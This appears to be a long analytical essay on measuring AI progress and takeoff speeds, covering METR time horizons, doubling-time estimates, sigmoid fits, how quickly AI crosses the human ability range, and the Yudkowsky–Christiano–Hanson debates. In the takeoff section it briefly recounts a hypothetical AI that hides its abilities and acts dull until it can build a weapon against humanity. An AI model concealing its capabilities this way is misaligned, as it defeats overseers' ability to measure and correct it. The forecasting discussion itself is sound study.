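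Yampolskiy is less willing to grant the premise. He points out that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher, but this is true only of questions that the person could have answered with more time. He also suggests that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game of chess, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. He calls Walsh's argument speculation until somebody runs the experiment on a simulated dog. That seems fair, but his own suggestion is equally speculative. His best example is an old Intel 286 processor, which failed to recognise live speech only because it was too slow, so speeding it up would fix the problem.

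Yampolskiy's dog, unlike Walsh's, learns. The same distinction applies to compute in language models. More compute at answering time gives a fixed model longer to think, but a model too weak for a problem stays too weak. More compute in training changes the model, and larger models have solved problems that smaller ones could not. Walsh's objection therefore does little to refute the claim that more training will make a machine more intelligent than people.

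### Waiting for the results of experiments

Even a mind that is good enough to benefit from speed can only hurry the part of a job that consists of thinking. If a share w of the time goes on waiting for the outside world, and the mind does the rest k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If a ten-year drug project consists of two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work and trials, doubling the speed of thought shortens it to nine years. The next doubling shortens it to eight and a half, and all later doublings together save only another six months.

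Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examined this limit with a simulation in which an agent picks hypotheses from a pool and tests them one at a time. Most are duds, but confirming a useful one can make others testable. Intelligence in this model is β, the probability that the agent picks the best hypothesis available instead of picking at random.

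If a fraction r of the pool is useful, the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. For agents with β of 0.9 and 0.1, the better selector's advantage is therefore

(0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

The better selector finds the next useful hypothesis only 1.7 times as fast when half the pool is useful, because random picks do nearly as well. It is 6.2 times as fast when one in twenty is useful. As useful hypotheses become rarer, the advantage approaches 9, the ratio of the two values of β, and it can't exceed that however hard the problem is.

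Luuk ran each setting 100 times and recorded how long the agents took to make every gain available to them. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. The approval gates add extra delays to ten key hypotheses to represent things like a required sign-off.

| Setting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | Perfect selector (β = 1) | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
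| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approval gates | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approval gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The perfect selector always picks something useful when it is available, but it still needs 902 units in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. In each setting, that is about the time it takes to run nine tests in a row. Approval gates slow the better selectors most, because those agents lose little time to anything else. In the digital setting, the gates slow the agent with β of 0.9 by a factor of nearly 5 and the agent with β of 0.1 by a factor of 1.6.

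Much of this result follows from the inputs Luuk chose for the simulation. The hundredfold difference in test time accounts for almost all of the gap between 902 and 9.4, although the physical setting also has more complicated interactions between hypotheses. The cap on the advantage depends on an ordinary researcher's β, which nobody has measured. Since β can't exceed 1, the largest possible improvement is tenfold over a researcher at 0.1 and a thousandfold over one at 0.001. In the physical setting, Luuk's weakest agent, at 0.0009, was 82 times slower than the agent at 0.9.

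The result also depends on the assumptions that each test gives a yes or a no, with no partial information about other hypotheses, and that the agent can't learn anything by reasoning alone. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption. A brilliant scientist might design an experiment that settles ten questions at once, or build an instrument that makes all later experiments faster. Luuk replies that building and checking the new instrument would take time, but concedes that the simulation leaves out the faster tests that would follow. Running many experiments in parallel would also help, but it wouldn't shorten any one of them, so a trial with a five-year follow-up would still take five years.

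The simulation doesn't measure how much superintelligence would speed up science, but it shows that anyone who expects very fast progress in drugs or materials has to believe that research can get by with few slow tests in a row or that the tests can be made quick. Physicists have sometimes waited a long time for one answer. They predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, such as finding flaws in software, where a test can take seconds and an agent can run many at once. Mathematics doesn't need a laboratory either, although searching for a proof takes time. Work in such fields can be quick in absolute terms, even though the cap on the advantage still applies. AI research is largely similar, but its experiments need compute, which is in limited supply.

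## Doubling times measured in current AI systems

Software work can be tested quickly, which is often not true of laboratory science, and it is where researchers have most closely measured AI progress in a unit that can double. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, much faster than the eighteen-month schedule.

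### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody has finished a task, or nobody has tried, a researcher or an expert estimates its length.

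Each AI system then attempts every task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success.

The curve is shallow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, gives about 70 minutes as the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. These two figures imply a β of roughly 0.6, so the model should complete 60 percent of six-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks. With that slope, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about 1.5.

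The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length refers to a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

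### The series and its ceiling

The first four rows below come from METR's January 2026 release, and the last from its data after a correction in March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
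| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the estimate depends on how early the fit starts.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 5.4 years |
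| 2023 | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 2.4 years |

The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. For the period since 2023, METR's older set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, and the new set gave 131. METR's move to new testing software made little difference. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's measured horizon by 35 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, so the measured growth between the two models was faster. METR thinks the new set is better, but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different trend.

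The March correction fixed a mistake in METR's software, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing the mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from about 5.3 hours to about 4.9 hours.

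The same post shows that better performance can lower a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. Other reasonable choices also lower the figure. Leaving out the publicly available tasks brings it to 7 hours 11 minutes, and allowing for errors in the task lengths might reduce it by 25 to 40 percent.

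Errors of this size have little effect on a forecast if they affect every model equally. If a model's true horizon is 40 percent shorter than the measured one, the measurement overstates its progress by about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months at 131 days per doubling. As in the crossing formula, the level matters less than the doubling time D. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the lead researchers, treats the slope of the long-run trend as the important result and any single model's horizon as imprecise. He says he has no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

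*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that determined the results for much of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train for them even unintentionally. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. These are fair criticisms of the time horizons measured for individual models. But they would make the trend false only if the bias grew steadily from model to model, which training on public topics could conceivably cause.

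The suite no longer has enough hard tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Only 31 of its tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, that was still the last entry in the tracker's log on October 6.

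### What a 61-fold rise means

The horizon rose 61-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, doubling about every five months. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, rose 19 percent, from 125.8 to 150.

Neither number measures how many times more intelligent GPT-5 is than GPT-4. The index has no natural zero, so a percentage increase in it means as little as a percentage increase in degrees Celsius. Minutes do have a natural zero, but the factor of 61 depends partly on the tasks in the test. On METR's older tasks, the same models scored 5.4 minutes (GPT-4) and 138 minutes (GPT-5), a factor of 26.

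Equal multiples of task length may also not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on all 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was not much harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On tasks held back from the fitting, their method predicted success better than METR's, mainly for systems with horizons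 of 2 to 15 minutes.

In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they also give each system an ability score. The scale works much like chess ratings, in that a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. With a suitable choice of zero and unit, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly, so exponential growth in horizons appears as a straight line on the ability scale.

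### Five thousand times GPT-4

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a nearly pure fixed-doubling argument in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that advanced AI is dangerous in an economy that aims at endless growth. To show how little time there is, they cite METR's trend, in which the length of task that AI completes with 80 percent success has doubled about every seven months. They read this as AI systems "becoming over three times more capable each year" and, extrapolating to 2030, expect systems about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5.

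The arithmetic is right. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each take a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. But the word "capable" has replaced "able to do longer tasks", which is what was measured. If GPT-4 could do one-minute tasks at 80 percent reliability, a system with a 5,000 times longer horizon would do 83-hour tasks at the same reliability, or about two weeks of a programmer's work. That would matter a great deal to programmers, but few people would call someone who can be trusted with a two-week project 5,000 times more capable than someone who can be trusted with a one-minute errand. Capability could also be measured by the odds of success on a given task. With the slope of Opus 4.6's curve, a 5,000 times longer horizon multiplies those odds by about 160.

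The figure also depends heavily on the doubling time, D. This table projects GPT-5's 214-minute time horizon to the start of 2030 using each of METR's three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Multiple of GPT-5 | Horizon at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 290 | 6 working months |
| 131 days | 5,000 | 9 working years |
| 89 days | 290,000 | over 500 working years |

Nobody could time a person on a task that takes 500 years. Even for tasks that take months, the time horizon starts to lose its meaning, because METR's tasks are all self-contained and most months-long work involves other people. METR says its tests don't show whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets a manager's feedback for three years or someone who works entirely alone.

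O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. The evidence is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of computer work, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models process images poorly. METR also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A single multiple for "capability" would have to average over these differences between tasks.

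### Half the time and four times in five

An assistant that fails half the time is useful only if someone can easily check its work. Time horizons are far shorter at 80 percent reliability.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length 14 or 15 months after they reach 50%. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so the 80% horizon reaches each task length later but doubles about as fast.

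The 80 percent figures are less reliable than the others, though. METR fits only two numbers per model, h and β, and reads both horizons off the same curve. If a model improves only on very long tasks, its curve flattens and its 80 percent horizon can fall.

People also disagree about what an 80 percent horizon should mean. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for AI that one a standard deviation harder than average is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. He put the 80 percent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length. For tasks picked at random, which is what an employer would care about, he got 0.8 minutes, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR had reported 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied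 that his own model, which also averages over random tasks, gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The two definitions agree at 50 percent, and in Moss's model the choice between them changes the forecast dates by only about a year.

Some work is worth delegating only to a model that succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Extrapolating METR's curve would give Opus 4.6 a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR says that measuring it would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. It also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can delegate, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

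METR mentions a good argument that growth must eventually become super-exponential. An AI system with fully general ability would have an infinite horizon, and doubling on a fixed schedule never reaches infinity. Ord compares the horizon with the time between mistakes, which makes this much less dramatic. If a system's error rate drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and then to 0.01 percent, the time between its mistakes goes up tenfold at each step, and it becomes infinite when the errors stop. A horizon that rose this way would show only that the system had become perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR uses.

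### A sigmoid forecast and its test

Exponential growth usually ends, and it often turns out to have been the early part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially, straightens out and then levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's older data on 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025. If the fit is right, AI progress was already slowing when the last of these models came out.

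Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured the error in minutes, so the early years hardly affect the result. Missing a recent model by 20 minutes gives a squared error of 400, while predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, gives 29. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't strict.

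A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Near that point, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's older tasks in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. That result alone is weak evidence against the sigmoid, since its interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours on METR's newer tasks. GPT-5's score was 55 percent higher on those tasks than on the older ones. If the ceiling rises by the same proportion, it is about 5.2 hours, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. The simple sigmoid was probably wrong within days of the preprint, which is dated February 9, 2026.

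Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better so far. In it, a system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for its written reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids keeps growing quickly until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. Moore's trend line for chips also combined several sources of growth, and it looked smooth until one of them ran out. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the language models and June 2026 for reasoning. METR's log ends a month before the second date, too early to test it.

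METR objects to fitting sigmoids because the left half of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. Until growth slows, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Moss fitted an exponential, two super-exponential curves and a saturating curve to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. All four predicted the outcomes of individual tasks about equally well, but the saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all eventually did. Those data don't distinguish between the curves, so anyone who picks one is relying on a view about how AI works.

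### Whether the doubling time has changed

If the doubling time were fixed, METR would get about the same figure whichever years it used. The fall from 196 days to 131 to 89 suggests that the pace picked up, probably around the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon doubled about every 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every 89 days from there to GPT-5, and every 104 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

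These results look more like a single speedup around the end of 2024 than a doubling time that keeps shrinking, although three periods are too few to establish either. Estimates from shorter periods are unreliable. Splitting the last period at Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 190 days before it and about 60 days after, and nothing in AI research changed that much between the two.

The doubling time since GPT-5 also depends heavily on how long the hardest tasks take people. METR's estimated lengths are often wrong by a factor of three or four, and the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated. One of METR's adjustments for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and has little effect on models before Opus 4.5. With that value, the doubling time since GPT-5 is 166 days, which removes most of the acceleration relative to the earliest period.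 METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. Timing people on the 26 long tasks that lack measured human times would do more to settle the question than another statistical model.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* accepts that growth has sped up to tenfold a year, a doubling every 110 days, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. The post links the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and expects the slowdown once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of the computing budget. Developers can quickly multiply a small part of that budget, but not one that already accounts for much of the total. If that is right, the doubling time will lengthen again even if there is no ceiling on what AI can do.

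So far, forecasters who relied on the slower trend have mostly had to revise upwards. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's guess that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, even the old doubling time of 196 days implied about 38 hours by December.

A separate series, on which models must answer at once without writing out any reasoning, has gone the same way. A forecast based on its data from 2019 to April 2026 put the horizon at about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute got about 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. But Astra solved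 nearly everything in the paper's test, so anything from 8 minutes to an hour remains possible, a range of about three doublings.

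## How writers on takeoff argue from doubling times

If a mind's intelligence doubles on a fixed schedule, the doubling time is the same before and after it reaches human level. A graph of the first ten doublings looks the same as a graph of the next ten, apart from the labels on the vertical axis. The mind's arrival might still feel sudden, because people may be so close together on the scale that a steadily growing machine passes nearly all of them in a short time.

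### How long the human range takes to cross

Suppose that the best human has k times the capacity of an ordinary one. A mind whose capacity doubles every D then goes from the ordinary person's level to the best person's in

D × log2(k)

The last column of this table uses 131 days, METR's doubling time for the time horizons of models released since 2023.

| k | Crossing time at D = 18 months | Crossing time at D = 131 days |
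|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.5 months | 18 days |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 4.3 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 3.6 years |

Within each column, growth is equally steady in every row. On the eighteen-month schedule, machines take eighteen months to go from the level of the average human to that of the best if k is 2, and about fifteen years if k is 1,000. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that this matters for safety because the width of the human range determines how long people have between AI that is useful enough to affect the economy and AI that is capable enough to threaten their existence.

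In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, which is a doubling time of 7.6 months. Its yearly scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 2.7, 8.1, 24, 73 and 219. Nobody can measure this score directly. Alexander suggests that somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about progress on some benchmark in the year the score goes from 5 to 15, and that everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Once researchers find the right metric, they see that the rate of progress was constant.

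IQ has no true zero, so a score can't meaningfully triple. "Effective IQ" therefore has to be an invented ratio scale, and Alexander chose where people fall on it. He placed ordinary people and geniuses within a factor of about three of each other. If he had placed the best human a thousand times above the average, the same AI would have taken more than six years to get from average to best.

### Narrow or wide

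Eliezer Yudkowsky has long held that the range of human intelligence is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model* he draws the everyday scale of intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he prefers, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues to the right. Alexander gives the reasoning in an earlier Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Measured by number of neurons, differences in brain structure or the evolutionary work required, the gap between a mouse and a chimp is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimp level in 2030 might therefore reach average human level on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's level on January 2.

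A fixed doubling schedule can't plausibly take an AI from the level of an average person to Einstein's in a day. At eighteen months per doubling, capacity grows by 0.13 percent a day, so Einstein would have to be only 0.13 percent more capable than the average person. To cross a realistic gap in a day, the AI would have to be growing far faster by then than any doubling time in this argument allows, and Yudkowsky does expect its growth to speed up.

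Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting at the research group AI Impacts, looked at how long machines had taken to cross the range of human performance. Chess programs took about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The group also has figures for Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), English draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*), a video game and image recognition.

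| Task | Range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman, 1957–2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman, about 1956–1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman, before 1987 to 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet image classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Chess is the one case in which the data give a value for k. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, and the program that overtook the best human in 2006, Rybka 1.2, had 2,902. The difference of 2,102 points is 17.5 doublings of strength, in the sense of the odds of winning, so programs doubled their strength every 2.8 years on average. By this measure a world-beating player is about 180,000 times as strong as a beginner. Even on an eighteen-month schedule the crossing would have taken 26 years. (The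 starting point is shaky. Moravec's diagram puts a 1957 program at about 800, and Grace's group could find no source for it.)

Brain size gives a much shorter time. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. A mind on the eighteen-month schedule would cover that range, a factor of 1.4, in about nine months. Neither measure is intelligence itself, and Alexander treats brain size as a very weak proxy, but the gap between nine months and 26 years shows how little anyone can say about crossing times before choosing a measure.

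Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from the skill level at which people start measuring. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional without a handicap, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs crossed the professional range in about six months, but took more than thirty years to cross the whole range from beginner upwards.

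### Why games took so long

Grace's own explanation is that variation between people is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to build. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and some of them impair thinking. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean adding a random part would improve it. Human brains could therefore be nearly identical in design and still differ widely in performance.

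Alexander found this incomplete, because a mouse still seems much further from an ordinary person than an ordinary person is from Einstein. He considered the idea that human brains are poorly suited to chess, like a powerful gaming computer locked to run only Minecraft, whose owner has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The worst players would then be almost as bad as possible, and the human range in chess would cover nearly the whole scale. Self-driving cars are evidence against this idea. Driving uses the vision and coordination that brains evolved for, yet when he wrote his post, the cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

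Perhaps machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others, so their average performance falls within the human range. Alexander found it strange that the average fell there so often. A reader suggested that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both sides have a chance, which is a simple answer but probably a large part of the truth.

Alexander last considered the possibility that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and people really are spread out in intelligence. He imagined a zoological IQ on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. With linear progress, a project that reached chimp level in five years would need another 45 to reach Einstein. If intelligence instead doubled every eighteen months, the tenfold rise from chimp to Einstein would take five years, and going from the average person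 to Einstein would take as long as going from a mouse to a chimp.

He had the same problem with the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. He didn't know whether to say that the chimp is further from the mouse, because the factor between them is five rather than three, or further from the human, because the difference is five units rather than two. The doubling argument depends on the factors, because growing by equal factors takes equal time. An exponentially growing machine can therefore cross the human range quickly even if that range is wide in absolute units.

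Language models have since moved quickly through the range of human ability in competition mathematics. At the end of 2024 the best of them were only beginning to reason through hard mathematics. By the following summer, two systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians in which an ordinary adult would struggle to solve a single problem. But the Olympiad covers a small part of mathematics, and the same systems still failed at long office tasks that average employees manage.

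Yudkowsky has conceded that he underestimated how long AI's general ability would take to go from that of an apparent village idiot to that of an apparent Einstein. He added that even this took less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Whether that is slow depends on what one expected. An essayist whom Noahpinion quoted in 2026 invites readers to talk to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and to ask which is smarter. The essayist thinks machines have passed most people and is puzzled that the change felt incremental, with "No takeoff. No explosion."

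### What takeoff speeds measure

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom's fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and his moderate takeoff takes months or years. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

How long a takeoff lasts depends on where it ends as well as on D. Thorstad quotes writers who imagine a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. At eighteen months per doubling, getting there from human level takes 10 to 15 years, which is somewhere between moderate and slow in Bostrom's terms. A thousandfold rise within a week would be a fast takeoff, but capacity would have to double every 17 hours. The doubling mind of the thought experiment therefore never has a fast takeoff.

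Paul Christiano prefers a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so in a slow takeoff annual growth would rise from under 3 percent to about 19 percent, and only later to 100 percent. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance, so he is less of a gradualist than his reputation suggests. The word "slow" is confusing because he argues that the upheaval would start sooner in a slow takeoff, with weaker AI already transforming the economy. His essay, which he and Yudkowsky later discussed passage by passage, includes the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress."

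To see how the test applies to a fixed schedule, suppose human output stays constant at 1 and machines add an amount that starts tiny and doubles every D.

- With D at eighteen months, total output eventually doubles every eighteen months too, and never in a single year. It does double over four years, so the takeoff is slow.
- With machine output growing tenfold a year, total output first doubles within a year starting from the point at which machines add 0.125. The total is then only 1.125, so no four-year doubling has come first, and the takeoff is fast.

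The doubling time is fixed in both cases, but the calculation assumes that output rises in proportion to the machines' capacity. Two of Yudkowsky's objections are to that assumption. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology works, and during that time the cars add nothing to output. A machine might also hide its abilities. Alexander's example is an AI at IQ 200 that doubles every six months and believes it needs 800 to build a weapon against humanity. Its best plan is to act dull for a year, and nothing unusual appears in output figures during that time. More fundamentally, Yudkowsky expects AI progress itself to be discontinuous, much as the first nuclear bomb arrived without a slightly worse one before it.

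Output can also rise without any mind improving. A company that ran a million copies of a machine with ordinary human ability would add a great deal to the economy, even though the smartest people would still be smarter than the machine.

The economist Robin Hanson takes his doubling times from the whole of economic history. He divides it into growth modes, each roughly exponential and much faster than the one before. The economy of hunters and gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. Growth sped up by factors of roughly 280 and then 60. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

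Two jumps are a weak basis for a forecast, and we can learn even less about minds from Hanson's modes than from Christiano's test. The economy's doubling time fell by a factor of more than 16,000 between the first mode and the third, yet farmers and factory workers had much the same brains as hunters. Their societies had more people, better tools and more accumulated knowledge.

Hanson nonetheless counts as a gradualist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book-length account of their disagreement ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). In Alexander's summary of the original 2008 debate, Hanson expected many people to improve many technologies over decades, while Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to unimaginably superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. An economy that doubles every month could still fit Hanson's view if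 thousands of firms share the growth and no single machine gets far ahead of the rest.

### Exponential growth without an explosion

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected in a post for the university's technology policy centre, CITP, that exponential growth does not imply an explosion. A savings account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Felten points out that even computing power, which doubled every eighteen months for decades and improved about ten-billion-fold, did not fundamentally change human existence. People don't value computing power for its own sake, and turning it into health or happiness brings sharply diminishing returns.

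The savings account example shows that exponential growth need not lead to catastrophe. Moore's law is a weaker example against the doubling mind, because the thought experiment also predicts an uneventful period while the machine is below human level. A ten-billion-fold increase is about 33 doublings, and if all of them happened below human level, the lack of upheaval so far is little evidence of what the next few will bring.

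Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue that equal steps can have very unequal effects. In Alexander's account of the argument, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimps and again from chimps to humans. The first quadrupling produced a somewhat cleverer ape, while the second produced a species that could develop mathematics and nuclear weapons. Each quadrupling is two doublings, which would take three years if intelligence doubled every eighteen months.

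Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities could go unused until they happened to help survival. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department and then opens one. AI developers want useful machines from the start, so they would not leave such an easy gain unused. This argument persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the chimp example. It is reasonable for gains that developers can see, but they can still miss some.

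Felten also asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, where exponentially more computing power has brought a straight-line rise in Elo ratings. If a machine's rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T would grow roughly as T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. He finds such diminishing returns very plausible but says nobody knows. However, his straight line depends on the Elo scale, and the same chess record is exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

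*Why AI may not foom* also concludes, by a different argument, that an AI could match the whole research community and still improve slowly. It imagines that AI research starts in 2000 and that by 2080 it has produced a machine as good at research as all the world's AI researchers together. The machine embodies 80 years of the community's progress and adds another year's worth each year. That is an annual return of 1.25 percent, so its software takes about 55 years to double in quality (the post says 58).

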